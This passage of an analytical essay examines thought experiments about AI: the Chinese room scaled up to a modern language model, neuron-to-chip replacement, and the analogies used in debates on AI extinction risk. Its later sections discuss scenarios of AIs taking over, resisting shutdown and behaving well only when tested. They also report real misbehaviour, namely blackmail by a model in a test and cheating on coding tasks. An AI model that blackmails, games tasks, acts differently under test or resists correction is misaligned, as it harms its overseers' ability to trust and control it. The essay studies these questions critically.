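| 100 sums of single digits (Book B) | Works column by column | Yes |
| 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers (Book D) | Works two columns at a time | Yes |
| 10²⁰ sums of ten-digit numbers (Book C) | Adds each number to a running total | Yes |
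| The same 10²⁰ sums, but the task is to add only two numbers | Looks up the answer in one step | No |

The last two rows use the same table but get opposite verdicts, so the size of the table can't determine the verdict. Levesque's reason for the difference is that the user of Book C breaks the problem into steps and could easily continue to a list of thirty numbers, whereas someone who looks up a single answer has no method to extend. Size still matters indirectly, because once the task is large enough, looking up the whole answer is physically impossible and only a method will work.

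Levesque concludes that nobody could fake Chinese conversation either, because it is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers. He is right that the rulebook can't be a giant table. Searle never said it was, since his 1980 version has rules for relating symbols to one another. But readers can easily picture the man looking up finished answers, which would require a book that couldn't exist.

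Saying that a man who memorised the real book would understand Chinese is a further step. Levesque admits that someone who has learned Book B may never have heard of addition and need not realise that the marks stand for numbers. We can still say that this person knows how to add, because adding mostly means following a suitable method. Searle's man is in a similar position with Chinese, but understanding a language seems to require knowing what the marks stand for. Levesque has shown that the man must have a skill, and the dispute is about whether that skill amounts to understanding.

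Two papers from 2026 turn the contrast between tables and methods into a measure. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description. A system "memorizes" if its description has to grow with the number of outputs, and "knows" if a fixed description covers more and more of them. Oddly, an ordinary adding circuit doesn't know addition under this definition, because it needs more gates to add larger numbers. Choi doesn't address consciousness, but claims to refute Searle's premise about syntax wherever correct outputs can be specified. The refutation depends on defining meaning as an arrangement of functions that gives correct outputs, which Searle would reject.

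*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Fagan, 2026) compares a system that stores a response for every input with one that generates the same responses from a compact set of rules. It scores each system by dividing the amount of successful output by the amount of stored information needed to support it. As the permitted inputs get longer, the stored-response system's score falls towards zero, while the compact system's doesn't. This measure captures the difference between Book A and Book B well, but nothing in the formula justifies Fagan's name for it, "operational consciousness". Book B would score far higher than Book A, yet nobody thinks that Book B, a pamphlet about sums, is conscious, or that a person becomes more conscious by using it.

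Real language models also don't fit neatly on either side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that such models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small components that each handle a narrow numerical pattern. This is neither a table of answers nor the general method in Book B. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the state of the board internally, and when the researchers edited that representation, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Because a giant table is impossible, a model must have some organisation, but we have to look inside to find out which.

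### The room with a language model in it

Searle had to assume a program that could pass the Turing test. Van Duijn and colleagues report that current language models can pass it, so we can now calculate what the man in the Chinese room would have to do.

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each parameter it uses for a token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token and the man does one operation a second, a single token would take him 2 × 10¹² seconds, or about 63,000 years. At 500 parameters a page, the rulebook would have two billion pages, in the upper part of Hofstadter's guess of millions of pages, if not billions. Printed on both sides of ordinary paper, it would make a stack about 100 kilometres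 high.

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The book is as long as before, but each token now takes the man about 2,000 years. He also has to process every token of the question, so a question and an answer of twenty tokens each would take him about 80,000 years. Hofstadter had imagined an answer perhaps once a century. Memorising the book first, as Searle proposed in answer to the systems reply, would take the man about 32,000 years at one parameter a second.

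With these figures, it is still obvious that the man understands no Chinese. But they matter for Searle's next step, from the man to the whole system, because few readers have a reliable intuition about two billion pages of decimals.

Searle did consider neural networks, the family to which language models belong. In 1990 he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who each do the work of part of the network. Churchland and Churchland responded that copying a brain this way, with one person for each neuron and a child for each connection, would take at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They also noted that no single neuron understands English. Searle answered that one man working step by step can compute anything the gym can, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, the gym doesn't either. This shows that parallel processing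 doesn't expand what a system can compute. But Searle again infers from the man's lack of understanding that the system doesn't understand either, which can't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

### From neurons to chips

Searle regards the possibility of thinking silicon as "up for grabs", as long as the silicon has the relevant causal powers of a brain. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, one of the original commentators on Searle's 1980 paper, tested this requirement with a gradual change. Suppose someone replaces your brain cells with chips, a few at a time, and each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. Pylyshyn suggested that you would keep talking just as you do now but, if Searle is right, would eventually stop meaning anything by it.

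This story is appealing partly because no single chip seems able to eliminate meaning. That is poor evidence that the material is irrelevant. Removing a single grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. By itself, the gradual replacement shows that we can't imagine a sharp boundary, but meaning could still disappear gradually.

Chalmers (1995) addresses this possibility in his version, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the all-silicon duplicate has no conscious experience. Then experience must either vanish suddenly at one replacement, which would make a single neuron implausibly important, or fade along the way. If it fades, someone halfway through the series who watches a loud, colourful basketball game has only a dull, washed-out experience of it. But the chips preserve all of the brain's functioning,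 so this person sincerely reports brilliant colours. He is rational and attentive, yet constantly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the duplicate is conscious.

The argument now depends on the claim that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about what he is experiencing, rather than on the difficulty of drawing a line. Our confidence in that claim comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons. Anyone who doubts that chips can support experience will also doubt that self-knowledge survives the operation, and has no reason to trust reports that the chips helped to produce. So Chalmers has a good argument for people who already think that self-knowledge depends on how a brain functions, but a much weaker one for Searle.

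In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle answers by telling the story from the patient's point of view. In one version, the patient realises he is going blind and wants to shout this out, but hears himself say that he sees a red object. Chalmers objects that the patient's horror would be a new belief with no corresponding change in how his brain functions. Searle can reply that beliefs depend on more than function, but he must then accept that the patient has thoughts with no effect on anything the patient says or does.

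Dennett had complained about this consequence in 1987. Searle agreed that if you found silicon chips in your own head, you would know that silicon can produce a mind. But if you found them in someone else's head, you would learn nothing about whether that person had a mind, even if the chips controlled their behaviour perfectly. Dennett found it strange to call this an empirical question when no evidence that other people could check would bear on it. That doesn't prove Searle wrong, but it means that no gradual-replacement experiment could settle the question for an observer.

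Chalmers's conclusion is also narrower than "material doesn't matter". Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* explains that the conclusion is compatible with the laws of nature allowing only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Dennett suggested one way this could happen: if each neuron uses the molecules inside it to compute its response, a chip simulating all those molecules might be unable to keep up. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that neurons have no way to exploit the speed of their molecules, and Dennett conceded that the idea was "very likely forlorn". But it does show how material could affect speed. A chip that gives the right response too late doesn't do the same job as the neuron, so Pylyshyn's story would then break its own stipulation that the chips do the same job.

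### What moves people's judgments

Psychologists can change the details of a case and measure how people's judgments shift. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a description together and estimates how much each affects people's judgments. The 1,163 participants read descriptions of AIs that varied in 11 features and judged how morally wrong it would be to harm them. Every feature made harming the AI seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from prosocial qualities such as expressing emotions, recognising them in others and cooperating.

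With this design, no one has to read every version of a story. But the usual estimate from a conjoint experiment is the effect of one feature averaged over the settings of all the others, so it can hide interactions. For example, having a body might matter only for an AI that expresses emotions.

Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, used real text instead of descriptions. They showed 123 participants passages from a set of 99, taken from conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and related eight features of the text to how conscious the model seemed. It seemed more conscious in passages where it reflected on itself or expressed emotions, and less so in passages that concentrated on knowledge. The participants fell into seven groups that gave the features different weights. Because the passages came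 from real conversations, features could vary together, which makes it harder to tell which of them affected people's impressions.

Neither experiment shows which judgments are correct. A human-like body makes people more reluctant to harm an AI, which is a bias if bodies are irrelevant to moral standing but reasonable if having a body is part of being able to suffer, and the data would be the same in either case. Expertise doesn't settle the question, since in a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, researchers in natural language processing split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a nontrivial sense. For self-reflection, we do have an independent reason for caution, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce thoughtful passages about its inner life whether or not it has one. A reader who finds such a passage convincing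 has reason to ask whether the model would have produced the same words without an inner life.

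## Testing arguments about AI risk

People who argue about whether AI will endanger humanity often compare it with evolution, animals or invented creatures. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a tool, an alien and a demon. Critics often change the details of these comparisons, mostly without mentioning Hofstadter or his knobs. The review also describes a 2011 study that changed a single word, calling crime a "beast" for some participants and a "virus" for others. Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies, while those who read "virus" put more weight on public health, though most people in both groups still preferred law and order.

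### What selection for reproduction produced

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. They expect such an AI to have the wrong goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but it produced creatures that want food, sex and friendship, and that invented contraception. Early humans liked sweet food, which helped them reproduce while sugar was scarce, but someone watching them would have had trouble predicting that this taste would lead people to make ice cream.

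Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to make its outputs score better. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this, too, will produce motives with no simple relation to the developers' goals, and that the AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. A weak AI might behave well anyway, but with more power it could get what it wants in ways that never came up in training.

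*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* accepts that most people want children, which is an obvious objection to its claim, and changes the case to find out what parents value. If your children were going to move to silicon and no longer had genomes, would that destroy almost everything you cared about? In a harsher variant, someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who wanted genetic fitness above all else would gladly accept.

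The silicon children variant is a weaker test than it seems. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, natural selection favours heritable traits, whatever carries them, which is why animals don't fill their cells with spare copies of their DNA. By that standard, parents who would be happy with silicon children who took after them still want roughly what selection favoured. The same reasoning doesn't weaken the harsher variant, because few people would agree to die so that their traits could spread. Humans still seem to fall well short of maximising fitness, though by less than the silicon children variant suggests.

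### Genomes, parameters and upbringings

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, change what the process adjusts. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They compare evolution to training one program that then trains another. The second program may well have unpredictable quirks, but this is weak evidence about what happens when developers train a network directly.

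Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and think it makes things worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, the language model they use as an example, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, and genes that made people care about honesty were a simpler way to make them look honest. A large network has room for a huge number of conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly without being friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

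Both sides think this knob matters, but they disagree about its direction. Barnett and colleagues are right that direct training gives developers far more control over what a network does with inputs like those it trained on. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about why it does those things, because that affects what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist has a good reply, which is that networks are biased towards simple functions, and billions of examples leave much less room for strange solutions than evolution's sparse feedback did. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that gradient descent has some such bias, but think it is much weaker than natural selection's. We can't learn from the history of primates how strong this bias is in networks, or whether the simplest way for them to produce friendly text involves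 anything like friendliness.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to another part of the analogy, the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. People born today learn in the modern world. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he explains that each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, loses all of it at death, and passes on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two separate training runs than one trained system facing new inputs.

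This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence of how a finished network will behave somewhere new. But it doesn't explain away the fact that our ancestors weren't pursuing genetic fitness even in the environment that shaped them. The difference Pope describes also shrinks if an AI keeps learning after release.

A human lifetime may be a better comparison for gradient descent than evolution is, since human learning also changes the network that produces behaviour. Barnett and colleagues argue that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too. They conclude, "You do get what you train for." But they picked a norm that is easy to pass on, and when parents try to teach honesty, their children sometimes learn to avoid getting caught instead.

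Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Human Values Are Contingent* that an upbringing works only because of the child's particular brain. They suggest that early humans used their own brains as templates for predicting other people, and that this is partly why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't have a human body or start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch. They add that people's values differ a great deal, which is a problem for an engineer who needs a predictable result.

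*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a third comparison, between training an AI and breeding animals. Unlike natural selection, both involve someone choosing what to select for. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for intelligence as well as loyalty would stay roughly loyal even as they became smarter than us. The pessimist answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less, and selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae. The optimist says that such results surprise only breeders who haven't thought about what they are selecting for. That may be true, but the problem with selecting those hens is much easier to see after the experiment than before it.

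| | Natural selection | Human upbringing | Selective breeding | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The genome | Connections in the brain | The genome | Every parameter |
| Starting point | An earlier species | A human brain | An existing animal | A blank slate |
| Who chooses the target | Nobody | Parents and society | A breeder | Developers |
| Feedback | Survival and reproduction | A lifetime of experience | Which animals may breed | Billions of examples, then rewards |

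No comparison matches language models in every row. Upbringing is the closest match on what changes but the worst match on the starting point, which Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on most.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution shows only that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. To show that AI training is likely to do the same, one would have to know which differences between it and evolution matter. The essay compares relying on evolution now to arguing that a war already under way must have caused fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. Even poor evidence about that particular war would be better. In 2005 a broad analogy might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI, but researchers can now study the systems themselves.

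### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an image she took from an art podcast. Even if the animal is charming and you raise it as well as anyone could, it could tear off your face when it grows up. In 2024 Barnett asked why she had chosen those animals rather than a golden retriever.

Most of the fear disappears if we replace the chimpanzee with a golden retriever. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. One chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature can still turn out dangerous, and no number of gentle dogs refutes that. But the chimpanzee doesn't support the claim that AI will probably turn out dangerous, nor does the golden retriever refute it. Barnett thinks anyone who wants a probability from such cases should look for all the relevant ones, not just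 those that suit the conclusion, and see how often things go wrong.

The swap also changes the animal's breeding history. Dogs are tame partly because people have bred them for it over thousands of years, and nobody has done that with chimpanzees. A wolf pup raised by a family would be a better test of upbringing alone. Someone who prefers the golden retriever analogy therefore has to argue that training an AI is like both breeding and raising a dog.

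Defenders of analogies reply that we should judge an analogy by the specific point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and it is no objection that fields aren't made of string. On this view, Cotra's chimpanzee analogy is fine as a warning that good treatment doesn't guarantee good behaviour. It becomes misleading only if the listener also comes away thinking that AIs are wild animals with violent instincts. The defenders are right about what makes an analogy valid, but Barnett is complaining about its effect. The beast-and-virus study suggests that listeners don't reliably separate an analogy's point from its imagery.

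One proposal is to offer analogies in opposed pairs and explain why one is better or where AI falls between them. A reader who sees AI compared to both a chimpanzee and a golden retriever will at least notice that someone chose the animal. But whoever picks the pair also decides what counts as the middle, which would be different if the chimpanzee were paired with a toaster.

Barnett would prefer that people largely stop relying on analogies and argue directly about how AI systems work. He expects AIs to grow up inside human society and fill roles that people designed for them, which he calls a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Critics answered that this too is an informal picture, with no detailed model behind it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also opposes looking for a better analogy. For example, no everyday motion resembles that of a rocket in space, so someone who asks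 for a comparison will have to learn how rockets move instead.

### Dragons and enhanced humans

Another dispute is about whether slow AI progress could let developers find and fix an AI's faults along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave unfriendly dragons. In the story, the dragons' speed of growth makes little difference, because once they are mature they will look at each other, "nod and then roast you."

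Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That is a weak objection to a thought experiment. A better one is that the effect of speed depends on whether the keepers can change the dragons, and the story rules that out. Because its dragons are unfriendly from the beginning and stay that way, raising them slowly obviously makes no difference. If the keepers could learn from young dragons how to raise friendlier ones, extra years might matter a great deal.

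In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are predicting "endpoints, not pathways". They think AIs will keep improving, people won't be able to keep up, and power will move to the AIs. Once some group of AIs can take the planet's resources, they argue, the outcome depends on whether any of those AIs deeply care about people. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they add that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. For example, adding a little uranium to a lump can raise the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to from slightly less than one, where the reaction dies out, to slightly more than one, where it runs away.

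Barnett and colleagues replace the AI with people. In their version, genetic engineers make humans a little smarter each generation, until the enhanced humans could easily defeat everyone else. The engineers would have more than one try at making this safe, because they could watch for problems in many intermediate generations. They argue that AI will pass through similar stages, and give Microsoft as an example of something too powerful to switch off at will but not powerful enough to take over the world.

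The argument stipulates that some agents end up stronger than the rest of humanity, and that they have goals that would be disastrous for us and that we failed to correct in time. Both stories meet the first condition. The dragon story meets the second by assumption. The enhanced-human story tacitly drops it, since enhanced humans begin with human brains and human parents, and much of our confidence in them probably comes from that. A more neutral story would have creatures of unknown character that grow slowly while their keepers test and retrain them. Whether that story ends well depends mainly on how much a young creature's behaviour reveals about the adult, and neither of the original stories provides evidence about how much an AI's early behaviour reveals about its later behaviour.

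The enhanced humans raise an awkward question for Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people smarter. Joe Carlsmith raises a similar one in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). If a small difference in values becomes disastrous once a powerful enough agent acts on it, then other people's values should frighten us too, because they differ from ours. If small differences are tolerable, an AI with approximately human values might be tolerable too. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer in *Human Values Are Contingent*, where they accept that people would probably disagree about some things even with perfect knowledge, and say that by alignment they mean getting a superintelligence not to kill literally everyone. They can trust enhanced humans not to do that while expecting an AI's values to differ from ours much more than one person's differ from another's. But then they need the evolution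 argument, or something better, to show that the difference is so large.

### Experiments on real models

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book offers almost no experimental evidence. The book's supplement does list cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, whereas the book predicts alien motives. This is a fair reply to the prediction about motives. But presumably no developer was aiming for blackmail or antisemitism, so the cases still count against the claim that "You do get what you train for."

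Another thought experiment compares a friendly AI to a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody would think so without specific evidence. The comparison is meant to show that we have no more reason to suspect the AI of hidden motives. The coworker becomes less reassuring if the company put thousands of applicants through repeated trials and kept only those who brought cookies. The cookies would then be weaker evidence of generosity, though they still wouldn't suggest poison.

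Researchers can vary a network's training instead of imagining the change. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives an example from image recognition. A network that classifies ordinary photographs well can give nonsense answers about images built to fool it, so it evidently doesn't see what we see. After researchers train a network to resist such images, the ones that still fool it also affect people's perception. The pessimist replies that such work may make behaviour look more human without coming anywhere near the precision that safe goals require. They also disagree about how much precision safe goals require.

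Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see what it learned. In the optimist's favourite example, they trained a network on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. The network learned what it was trained to learn, but addition is unusually easy to recognise, and nobody has a comparable description of friendliness to look for.

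An experiment closer to the dispute would train two copies of a model to behave well, one on cases that closely resemble a test and the other on explaining why some conduct is wrong. Researchers would then give both copies unfamiliar problems. If a copy did well on the test but badly on these problems, it would have learned little beyond how to pass the test. Researchers could also replay a case of misbehaviour with one detail changed, for example by telling the model that its victim is a real person. If the model behaved just as badly, ignorance of the harm would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

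Any such experiment has to use models that people can still switch off and retrain. Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about an AI that could successfully resist, and nobody can safely test that. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Barnett and colleagues respond that a theory which predicts nothing about today's systems can't be falsified, and they are right to ask for predictions that researchers can check now. Researchers can repeat the experiment on each new generation of models, and a trend that held over several generations would be some evidence about the next. But the trend might not continue if there is a threshold ahead like the one in the uranium example, where the earlier measurements would have looked steady.
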